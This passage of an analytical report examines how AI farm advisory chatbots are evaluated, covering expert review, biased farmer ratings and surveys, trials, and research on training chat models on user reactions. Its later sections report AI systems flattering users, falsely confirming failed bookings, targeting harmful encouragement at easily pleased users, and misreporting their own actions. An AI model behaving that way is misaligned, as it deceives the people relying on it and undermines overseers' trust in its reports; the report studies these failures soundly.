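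The team also inserted 118 dosage errors into 38 sound answers. The dose check removed 114 of the errors and rejected none of the original answers. On a larger set of 350 inserted errors, it caught 85%. It checks only the dose, so it could pass an answer that gives the correct dose of a product for the wrong disease.

As in other RAG systems, staff can replace KrishokTech's guidance without changing the language model. Rebuilding the index took 0.2 seconds in a test. A fine-tuned model may keep recommending a withdrawn pesticide until developers retrain it or block the product's name. Singh and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning for stable principles and retrieval for information that changes quickly.

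Reza and colleagues tested only the system's components and have not measured its effect on farmers' decisions or harvests. The design also shifts some work to the call centre, with no guarantee that anyone there will answer.

### Where expert review falls short

Reviewing the most common questions first helps the most farmers per hour of expert time, but it leaves many questions unreviewed. If a million questions fell into 1,000 types and the 200 most common types averaged 3,500 questions each, the other 800 would average only 375 each but still total 300,000. Digital Green's other reasons for review bring in some of these questions, but the model's confidence is an unreliable guide because it can be high when the answer is wrong. FarmerChat's suggested questions also affect which questions are common, and Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* reports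 that the new version tailors its opening suggestions to the farmer's crop, location and season.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini's performance varied widely by topic. Its average F1 was 61.1% for irrigation but only 22.7% for when to harvest vegetables. The low figure is uncertain because the team split 211 test questions among 19 combinations of crop and topic, or about 11 each. Singh and colleagues attribute the low score to a shortage of training data on vegetables, which more reviews could fix. But they also point out that the best harvest time depends on the variety, the weather and the market. Experts can't include some of this information, such as next week's tomato price, in a reference answer.

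The review team had only four people, each with five to ten years of experience. If they reviewed all 11,966 answers themselves, they did about 4,000 reviews each, counting double reviews and rescored items. Most answers had only one reviewer. Double review also can't catch a mistaken belief that both reviewers share, which is a real possibility in a small team that trained together.

More ambitious systems would need far more expert time. Collis and colleagues report that Digital Green had 5,000 curated answers for Bihar in April 2025 and estimated that it would need more than 200,000 to give specialised advice to many kinds of farmers. The Bihar set was then growing by about 7,000 answers a year, and at that rate it would take more than 25 years to reach 200,000. Personalisation also adds work. With PaddyAI, PxD's staff would oversee messages for thousands of groups of farmers instead of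 tens.

Experts also correct drafts that the model wrote, and the draft may influence what they notice. A reviewer might correct the dose in a fluent answer about aphids but miss that it leaves out the cheapest treatment. A second reviewer who sees the same draft could easily miss the same thing. In Ghana, even the drafts that officers changed substantively kept more than 60% of the AI's wording on average. A model trained on corrected drafts therefore learns partly from its own text, which an expert has approved.

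Developers could measure this by asking experts to answer a random sample of questions without seeing a draft, as the AIEP agronomists did for their 114 reference answers. They could also insert known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewers catch, which is how the KrishokTech team tested its dose check.

Replacing scarce reviewers with language models is risky. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty computer programs. Most recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If one in seven farm answers needed correction, as in the Ghanaian workshops, about 143 of every 1,000 answers would be bad, and a model that performed similarly would approve at least 107 of them.

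Li and colleagues had more success with a larger model, which flagged 16 of the 19 drafts that officers had changed and only two of the 116 they had accepted. These counts imply an accuracy of 96%, but the paper reports 91.9%, so at least one of the figures is wrong. In the AIEP tests, a language model's average scores were close to the agronomists', but Collis and colleagues found only low to medium correlations between the two sets of scores. A model could help decide which answers experts should see first, but they would still need to spot-check the answers it approves.

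Even a perfect reviewer can only check an answer against what agronomists already know. In the two-variety example, an agronomist who relied on the early trials would have approved the advice to plant A. She would have learned that B was better only after someone grew it.

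## Whether farmers' reactions measure the quality of advice

Farmers who act on advice see results that no reviewer sees, so their approval could be valuable evidence. Approval is high by the measures operators usually quote. Collis and colleagues report an average net promoter score of about 60 from the survey of more than 800 users of the five AIEP systems. Researchers calculate this score by asking users how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a service, then subtracting the percentage who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. The survey company's usual scores for digital farm services were 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya.

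The same company interviewed 450 Kenyan FarmerChat users by phone in July and August 2025. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), 82% of those asked called the recommendations very trustworthy, 70% said they had applied some advice in the past 30 days, and 78% said the advice had given them a much better season. Digital Green cites a 70% figure from 60 Decibels as evidence that its approach "is working".

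| | Five AIEP systems, Kenya and Bihar | FarmerChat, Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers interviewed | More than 800 | 450 |
| Women | 38% | 28% |
| University, polytechnic or similar education | 30% | 51% |
| Net promoter score | About 60 | 63 |
| Reasons for not applying advice | Money or unavailable inputs: 50% | Plans to apply it later: 71%; money: 19%; unavailable inputs: 7% |

These figures describe farmers' opinions and what they remember doing. Whether the figures also measure the quality of the advice depends on which farmers respond, what they can judge and when they are asked. Ignored advice is also hard to interpret, because farmers often ignore advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

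### Who responds

Few FarmerChat users rate its answers, so Digital Green now relies more on the questions they ask.

When few people rate, the result depends heavily on who bothers. Suppose a share *q* of farmers are satisfied, and that satisfied and dissatisfied farmers press a rating button with probabilities *s* and *d*. The share of ratings that are positive is then

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

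If 70% of farmers are satisfied but the dissatisfied ones are three times as likely to rate the advice, only 44% of the ratings will be positive. If the satisfied ones are three times as likely to rate it, 88% of the ratings will be positive. An operator who sees only the ratings cannot tell that the same share of farmers is satisfied in both cases.

Approval can also rise because unhappy users leave. Suppose 600 of 1,000 farmers like the answers and 400 don't. If 90% of the first group and half of the second return the next month, approval among users rises from 60% to 73%, even though no answer has improved.

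Phone surveys can reach farmers who never press a feedback button, but not everyone answers. 60 Decibels sampled at random from 7,131 Kenyan contacts, and 19% responded. If nothing is known about the other 81%, the share who applied advice could be anywhere from 13% (if none of them did) to 94% (if all of them did). The true share is probably not near either extreme, but the survey's stated margin of error of about 4% covers only random sampling error, not the uncertainty from non-response. The list also included only people who had used FarmerChat since January 2025, so the survey missed anyone who had stopped using it before then.

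Respondents in both surveys were highly educated, perhaps because educated farmers use these services more or because they are more willing to talk to researchers. The first explanation doesn't seem to hold everywhere. 60 Decibels reports that among 1,374 Nigerian farmers interviewed by the national statistics bureau and a World Bank team, users of digital farm services were demographically similar to farmers in general, though farmers under 35 were more likely to use them. Even when users are representative, their feedback can be unrepresentative if only some of them respond.

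Records from iShamba, a Kenyan service, show how women's reactions can be missed. Farmers text questions to iShamba and human agents answer them, though the service plans to add an AI assistant. Ng'ang'a, Grossi and Wanjau (2025) analysed about five years of women's questions in *Advancing Gender Equity in Digital Agro-Advisory Through Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They cite an earlier finding that women made up only 15% of participants. About a quarter of the messages contained two words or fewer, such as "Tomato blight", perhaps because longer texts cost more or because the women found writing difficult. Most of the shortest messages were not in English.

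Agents referred 29.9% of the women's questions elsewhere, for example to a vet. Ng'ang'a and colleagues describe this as a gendered pattern, but their data included no questions from men, so it doesn't show that women received worse service than men. Each referral meant a further delay or a journey, which might put some women off asking again.

Data cleaning can also discard useful feedback. The researchers started with 9,000 messages. Removing duplicates left 4,450, and removing one-word messages and those not in English left 2,792. A developer who learned only from this last set would learn little from women who write in Swahili or send a single word. Some duplicates were popular questions from different farmers, but when one farmer repeated her question, it often meant that the first answer had not satisfied her. It makes sense to remove repeats from training data so that common questions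 don't dominate, but operators who want to know whether farmers are satisfied should keep the repeats.

### What farmers can judge

Higher approval does not always mean better understanding. In the Kenyan FarmerChat survey, women gave a net promoter score of 75 and men 57, yet only 58% of women found all the information easy to understand, compared with 66% of men. Women were more likely to have discovered FarmerChat at a training session (42% against 15%), and Digital Green ran some sessions for women only. Women may therefore have been rating the help they got from people as well as FarmerChat's answers.

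Many respondents also had little basis for checking the advice. All or most of it was new to 61% of respondents, and 83% had never had access to a similar service. Most of the confidence farmers reported can't have come from seeing the advice work, because 79% of those who had applied none of it said FarmerChat had made them much more confident in their decisions, compared with 85% of those who had applied all of it.

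60 Decibels combines three answers into a measure of "meaningful use", which it describes as a predictor of impact. A meaningful user gives a recommendation score of 9 or 10, says the service met all or most of her needs, and credits it with a much better season. The share of meaningful users was 61% for FarmerChat, against a Kenyan benchmark of 27%. Since all three answers are the farmer's opinions, the measure isn't independent evidence that her approval is justified.

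Only eight of the 450 respondents mentioned inaccurate information as a problem. FarmerChat's answers may well be mostly accurate, but some errors are almost impossible for a farmer to spot. In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (2023), an agricultural technology expert judged 49.4% of ChatGPT's answers incorrect. Asked which herbicides work against sowthistle, a common weed, ChatGPT named 2,4-D, dicamba and glyphosate. All three are real herbicides, so the answer looks sound, but sowthistle is resistant to 2,4-D and glyphosate, and in parts of Australia to dicamba too. Current models are far better than the one tested, but such an error would be just as hard to notice today.

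A farmer who sprayed would at least see the weeds survive, though she might blame the rain or a weak mixture. Harvests are harder to interpret. Suppose a farmer's yield varies from season to season with a standard deviation of 30% of its average, and bad advice lowers her average yield by 10%. If she compares one season before the advice with one season after, the second harvest has a 41% chance of being larger. Even if she compares the averages of five seasons before and five after, there is still a 30% chance that the bad advice will seem to have helped.

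Long experience doesn't always solve the problem. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) studied experienced Indonesian seaweed farmers, who tie small pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in the sea. The farmers paid attention to the spacing of their pods but not to their size, and most could not say what size they used. Trials suggested that they had the most to gain from changing pod size. Access to the trial data was not enough to change what the farmers did. They changed only after the researchers gave them a summary showing how pod size related to income. If a chatbot had given these farmers bad advice about pod size, years of ratings might not have exposed it.

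A farmer who follows good advice but uses bad fertiliser could reasonably conclude that the advice was bad. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, tested products from Ugandan markets. Fertiliser was missing 30% of its nutrient on average, and they estimated that less than half of the hybrid maize seed was authentic. They argue that farmers have trouble learning about quality because yields vary so much. Farmers can also distrust good fertiliser. In *Misperceived Quality*, Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues (2021) tested 633 fertiliser samples from sellers in a region of Tanzania and found that they met nutrient standards, but many farmers believed that adulteration was common. Some of the fertiliser looked degraded, and farmers wrongly took this as a sign of poor nutrient content.

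### When someone asks them

An immediate rating can't reflect harm that appears later. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reports on a farmer in Chuzhou, China, who asked an AI system how to deal with weeds and pests. He trusted the answer, acted on it without checking, and lost 24.7 acres of sesame seedlings. If he had rated the advice before spraying, he might well have rated it highly.

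Farmers can check other kinds of advice within a day. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a chatbot that sends irrigation advice over WhatsApp, based on readings from field sensors. In one message, it told a cotton farmer that soil moisture had dropped to 30%, that no rain was likely for five days, and that the field needed water by the next evening. A farmer can check the first claim by digging up some soil. Participants used the chatbot nearly every day during a 15-day phase. In an earlier phase, they had largely stopped using a dashboard by the second week. Regular use is a better sign that advice is good when farmers can check it this easily, but 15 days is too short to show any effect on the cotton harvest.

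The timing of the Kenyan survey raises a similar problem. In much of the Rift Valley, farmers plant maize around April and harvest it from about October, so many of those interviewed in July and August would not yet have harvested that year's maize. The 78% who reported a much better season may have been thinking of how the crop looked, their livestock or an earlier harvest.

Asking later also creates problems, because farmers forget where an idea came from. 60 Decibels reminded each farmer of recent questions she had asked FarmerChat, then asked what she had done as a result. The interviewers did not know what FarmerChat had answered. Analysts then compared the farmers' accounts with the stored answers.

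| Result | Share of the 450 farmers |
|---|---|
| Remembered at least one of their last three questions | 96% |
| Said they took an action or decision because of the answer | 66% |
| Reported an action that at least partly matched the answer | 49% |
| Reported an action that fully matched the answer | About 24% |

The last figure follows from the survey's finding that 39% of the 282 reported actions it compared were complete matches. Individual cases show why the difference between advice and action matters. One farmer asked how many meals a dairy cow needs per day, and FarmerChat recommended two or three balanced ones. He reported increasing the feed from 50 kg to 70 kg a day, adding young maize plants, and getting 22 litres of milk instead of 18. The stored answer did not tell him to feed more. Another farmer treated a cow's ear with garlic and oil, as FarmerChat had suggested, and then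 brought in a vet, which it had also recommended in general terms. The cow recovered, but it is impossible to tell whether the garlic helped.

Operators could get better evidence by timing each follow-up to suit the advice. For a spray, they might ask a week or two later whether the pest had gone, and for a seed variety, they would wait until after harvest. The follow-up should repeat the original recommendation and ask whether the farmer followed it, so that she doesn't rate advice the system never gave.

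Willingness to pay may reflect a more careful judgement than a rating does, especially among farmers who have used a service for several seasons. *Try before you buy* found that Nigerian farmers with no exposure to a tailored advice service would pay about $1 to $2 a year for different kinds of advice. After two years of exposure, farmers would pay 19% to 85% more, though still not enough to cover the cost of providing the advice. This suggests they found the advice useful, but they could still have overlooked the sort of errors the seaweed farmers missed.

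### Why advice goes unused

Whether farmers follow advice is not a reliable measure of its quality, because many who don't act on it have other reasons. Half of the AIEP farmers who had not acted blamed money or unavailable inputs. Most of the 137 FarmerChat users who had not applied any advice in the past 30 days said they planned to do so later. Farmers may have to wait months for the rains before they can use advice about planting. Only about 1% of the 137 said the information was inaccurate.

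Pethe gives the example of a Kenyan farmer whose maize has fall armyworm, a destructive caterpillar. An app identifies the pest correctly and recommends a chemical spray, but she can't afford it. If developers treated her inaction as negative feedback, they could penalise a correct diagnosis. They would do better to record the reason and have the system suggest a cheaper treatment, if an effective one exists.

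An agronomist who compared the app's answer with an official guide might give it full marks, even though it left the farmer with no way to save her crop. In this case the farmer's reaction measures whether the advice was useful to her, which the agronomist's score leaves out.

Farmers' actions are no clearer a sign that they approve of the advice. In a fifth of the cases that 60 Decibels compared, what the farmer did was unrelated to what FarmerChat had advised. In one case, FarmerChat recommended raising black soldier flies, whose larvae can be used as animal feed, but the farmer reported buying pesticides.

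### What farmers know better than experts

Farmers know local prices, soils and shops, and how much labour the household can spare. Early comments on FarmerChat pointed to answers that left out commercial brands because government rules prohibited naming them. A farmer in a shop needs to know which packet to buy, even if an agronomist might consider the chemical name sufficient.

Units of measurement cause similar difficulties. Farmers who use iShamba describe quantities in *debe*, a tin that holds about 20 kg of maize, or *gorogoro*, a 2 kg tin. A fertiliser dose in kilograms can be correct but hard to follow for a farmer without scales. An expert who verifies the dose can learn only from the farmer whether she could measure it.

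Farmers may also want something different from what experts score. IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026) reports that farmers value digital advice more for helping them sell than for helping them grow. If a larger harvest would fetch a low price, a farmer may be right to reject advice that would increase her yield. Experts can check facts more reliably than she can, but she is the better judge of whether an answer has practical value for her immediate need, a criterion in Singh and colleagues' scoring.

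Specific complaints are more useful than an overall score because developers can act on them. In the Kenyan survey, 13% of farmers wanted more detailed answers, 12% wanted simpler and more inclusive language, and 8% wanted advice better suited to their area. A net promoter score of 63 doesn't show what to fix, and it might stay the same if the pesticide doses became less accurate. A model trained to win approval could even raise its score without getting the doses right.

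### What randomised trials could add

A randomised trial can detect benefits and harms that farmers don't notice. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, the registered trial of FarmerChat, covers 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, with a planned sample of 3,000. A computer assigned 150 villages to each of four groups, which receive FarmerChat, a motivational video featuring a local farmer, both or neither.

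The trial's main outcomes are farmers' use of extension services, their knowledge and adoption of good practices, and their ability to make decisions. Secondary outcomes include production, income, consumption and food security. The trial covers two growing seasons and ends in March 2027. The researchers have not yet published results.

Good rainfall should benefit farmers in all four groups, so it won't make FarmerChat look effective. Farmers who receive the app and abandon it can remain in the comparison, whereas a survey of recent users would miss them. Assigning whole villages to groups reduces the risk that advice will reach farmers in the comparison group. That risk is considerable, since 79% of the FarmerChat users in the 2025 survey said they had shared its advice in the past 30 days.

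The trial measures the average effect of having FarmerChat, not the quality of each answer, so excellent advice about maize could hide harmful advice about potatoes. An average effect of zero could mean that the advice was poor, that farmers couldn't afford to follow it, or that they already knew it. To distinguish these, the researchers would need the app's records as well as the harvest data. They could also check whether farmers who rated the answers highly had better harvests, but farmers with more land or education might give higher ratings and have better harvests for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice.

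In April 2026, the researchers added a test involving farmer feedback. According to the AEA RCT Registry, which lists planned trials in economics, they divided the 300 villages with FarmerChat into three groups of 100. In one group, farmers meet to share their experiences and give feedback to Digital Green. In another, Digital Green introduces the app to more people in the village. The third receives nothing extra. The comparison could show whether discussing the advice helps the farmers who take part. It probably can't show whether their feedback improves FarmerChat, because farmers in the other villages would presumably also get any changes Digital Green makes in response.

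Even large trials can miss worthwhile effects. The AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes another FarmerChat trial, with about 2,600 households in 317 villages. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 21% in farm revenue. Casaburi, Kremer and Mullainathan's *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (2019) reports that text-message advice raised Kenyan farmers' yields by 11.5% in one trial but had no significant effect in a follow-up. If FarmerChat raised revenue by 11.5%, the Ethiopian trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Changes in farming practices may be easier to detect, but they show only that farmers followed the advice, not whether they benefited from it.

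A trial in northern Nigeria could test the link between approval and results more directly. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in 240 maize-growing villages, where all the farmers can use an AI adviser but are randomly assigned to four treatments. The main outcomes include trust, satisfaction, yield and gross margin (revenue minus direct costs). If the treatment farmers like best also gives them the highest margins, that would support using approval as a guide. If satisfaction differs between treatments but margins don't, or if the two move in opposite directions, developers would have a strong reason not to choose between versions of a system by ratings alone.

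## What happened when chat models were trained on user reactions

OpenAI and Meta have both trained chat models on the reactions of ordinary users and published accounts of the results. Their products collect far more reactions than any farm service does, and both companies trained directly on users' ratings, which no documented farm operator has done. However, neither company was trying to give good farming advice, and one of Meta's two projects aimed mainly to keep people chatting.

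### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. After supervised fine-tuning, developers used reinforcement learning to train the model towards answers that scored highly. The score combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal affected how the model behaved.

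For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. The new model did well on most of the company's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly called the problem sycophancy, which means telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy. The company launched the model because users had responded well.

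The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

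*How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a Slashdot summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but that others at the company overruled the team and decided to launch when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

The incident is weaker evidence about ratings than it first appears, because several things changed at once. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and did not report testing the ratings signal by itself. There were also signs of trouble before the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch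 with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March the company's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early.

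OpenAI's next major model was GPT-5, and the *GPT-5 system card* lists less sycophancy among its significant advances. Users then complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier". The company said its internal tests found no increase in sycophancy, according to *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its forum. OpenAI had reason to check, because warmth can reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief.

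In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026) writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. These faults differ from those of April 2025, but OpenAI had promised to make this kind of decision.

### Training for heart reactions

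A Meta experiment isolates the effect of user reactions better, because the researchers changed only how much those reactions counted in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the hearts that people can leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict whether a message would get one. They then trained three versions of a chat model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

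| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with no weight | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes replied to gibberish with repeated cheerful goodbyes. Both versions trained for hearts also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that training.

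Han and colleagues also found problems that are harder to notice than a stray "bye". Their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals because users seldom reward a refusal. A farm advisory model trained this way could get a low score for declining to recommend a banned pesticide.

The benefit was small in absolute terms. Users left hearts on about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score, which fell by 16%, came from another reward model trained on annotators' preferences, and it doesn't measure the share of answers that were wrong. Han and colleagues consider the version that gave user feedback a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance, and someone who favours learning from users could reasonably conclude that the problem was too high a weight rather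 than the feedback itself.

Few operators of farm advisory services could copy this method. If 0.1% of messages receive a heart, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. A service that answers 8,000 questions a day, as India's Kisan e-Mitra does, would need 34 years, though it could take less time with a smaller dataset or a button that users press more often. A farm advisory service is more likely to acquire these habits if it is built on a general model whose developer has already trained it on user reactions.

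### Pushing a reward model too far

Before using the heart predictor for training, Han and colleagues tested it on ten earlier versions of the chat model. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. A reward model this accurate can still be a poor training target. Developers fit it to answers that people have already judged, but training then moves the chat model towards whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any of those. Scores for such answers are less reliable, and training favours the answers whose scores are too high. If training continues long enough, the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

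*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight of them after the public launch in July 2024 and compared each with the existing model in a seven-day A/B test. The team measured engagement breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters, and engagement depth, which is how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions had positive results, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

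The exception was version 12. Before each release, the team calculated a predicted win rate, the share of prompts for which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. Successful versions usually had rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on conversations with ordinary users, which looked like the best result so far, but only 43.7% on conversations with internal testers. In the A/B test, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The model's use of emojis had also increased sharply.

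The team concluded that training had fitted the model too closely to the user conversations behind the reward model. It limited the predicted win rate to 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a large gap between the two rates as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The limit is based on one failure and a few successes, so another team would have to find its own. The gap may be a more useful warning for a farm operator, who could compare scores on farmers' questions with scores on questions that agronomists wrote.

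CharacterFlywheel's main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies. The team also built models to predict what users would do, such as continue the chat or give a thumbs-up, but decided against optimising them directly in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues give several reasons:

- **Delayed ratings:** Users often ignore an early clarifying question and rate the concrete answer that follows, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions.
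- **Thanks at the end:** Many ratings come as users are leaving, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the model learned to reward flattery.
- **Uneven ratios:** The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict ratings by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
- **Earlier turns:** The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.

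All of these could affect a farm service. If dairy farmers rated more generously than maize farmers, for example, a reward model could predict ratings quite well from whether the question mentions a cow. Meta still used two of the signals, but only to help choose among candidate replies when it assembled training data.

Two of the project's smaller findings are also relevant to farming. Reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply 72.5% of the time on data from that period but 57.5% on data from three months later (guessing would give 50%). The chat model also answered many Hindi speakers in English. The team found that its reward model was biased towards English replies and collected extra comparisons to correct this. The changes reduced such failures from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set.

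The model was trained for engagement, not correct advice, and it lost some accuracy. Version 7, the last before launch, answered 50.5% of questions correctly on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Meta model it started from. That loss may not matter to people chatting with an invented character, but it probably would to a farmer asking for a pesticide dose per litre.

### Simulated users who could be misled

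The most alarming results predate both companies' accounts. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mostly used Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers retrained Llama on these ratings.

The experiments covered four situations: therapy-style conversations, advice on whether to do something harmful, political questions and travel bookings. In the travel situation, the booking software failed, but the simulated user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was falsely confirming bookings or discouraging users from travelling.

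In the therapy conversations, the researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encourage harmful behaviour such as taking drugs, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

In farming, average accuracy could hide the same pattern. Suppose a service gives correct advice 90% of the time, then starts giving only wrong answers to the 2% of farmers who are easiest to please. Its overall accuracy falls only to 88.2%, but if it has a million users, this affects 20,000 of them.

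Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to change the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false confirmations in the booking task, but the model began steering users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

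Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, but argue that it only needs to resemble feedback from a small minority of real users. Current models are much more capable than the ones they used, which could make targeted manipulation easier to prevent or harder to notice. In a later experiment on real users, Meta's researchers found cheerful goodbyes and lower helpfulness, and did not report targeted manipulation. But they looked mainly at overall rates and sample conversations, so they could easily have missed harm to 2% of users.

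### How much of the problem comes from ratings

An operator might hope to avoid sycophancy simply by never training on ratings. Recent work suggests that this would help less than expected.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning alone was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, the largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from later training on problems with checkable answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies had disagreed about whether models are sycophantic before any of these training stages.

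These results don't rule out thumbs-up ratings as a cause of sycophancy, because the preference stage in these models used prepared pairs of answers, not reactions from people using a live product. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the fine-tuning data came from other companies' models, which had already been through preference training. Still, a farm advisory model fine-tuned only on answers that agronomists have corrected could be sycophantic from the start, because the general model it is built on is already sycophantic.

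People also don't prefer agreement as strongly as the usual explanation assumes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements, including votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In a collection designed to include people with diverse values, the gap was only 1.5 points.

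The Chatbot Arena gap grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim. For factual claims, it was 14.2 points when the claim was valid and 7.8 when it was contested. Farming questions are mostly factual, so the danger is probably smaller than the figures for moral claims would suggest. But the gap also rose with the stakes, from 7.8 points for the least consequential claims to 16.3 for the most consequential, and a farmer deciding whether to spray her only field has a lot at stake.

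Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another source of sycophancy that needs no training. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A farm service's stored record that a farmer likes to spray early could make the model more likely to approve of another early spray.

### A farmer asks whether to spray

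These effects could combine on a farm, as in this invented case. A maize grower finds a few caterpillars and asks what to do. The system can tell her to spray now, or to check plants across the field first and spray only if many are infested. Suppose spraying at once is right in 30% of such fields. In the other 70%, checking first is right because it keeps her from wasting money on a chemical she doesn't need. The system initially recommends spraying at once 20% of the time, without knowing which fields need it.

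Suppose also that 70% of farmers prefer "spray now" when they see both answers, because it is quick and sounds confident. In the usual formula for reward models, this preference gives "spray now" a lead of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 points. Reinforcement learning normally includes a penalty, β, for moving away from the original model. If training fully succeeds, then

new odds of "spray now" = old odds × e^(0.85/β).

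A smaller β means that training pushes harder towards what farmers like.

| | Share of answers saying "spray now" | Predicted win rate over the original | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | | 62% |
| β = 1 | 37% | 53% | 55% |
| β = 0.5 | 58% | 58% | 47% |
| β = 0.25 | 88% | 64% | 35% |

Nearly a third of farmers preferred the advice to check first, but with the weakest penalty almost no one gets it. Farmers' approval rises at every step while accuracy falls from 62% to 35%. The predicted win rate stays below Meta's 65% limit throughout, because that limit is meant to catch a reward model that predicts people's preferences badly, and this reward model predicts them perfectly. The fault would also be harder to notice than ChatGPT's flattery, because "spray now" looks like ordinary advice.

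Asking farmers again two weeks later might not help. Most of the fields had too few caterpillars to matter, so a farmer who sprayed would see healthy maize and could easily credit the spray, while a farmer who checked and found little would have spent an hour with no visible benefit. To see the difference, the operator would have to compare the two groups' harvests and pesticide spending.

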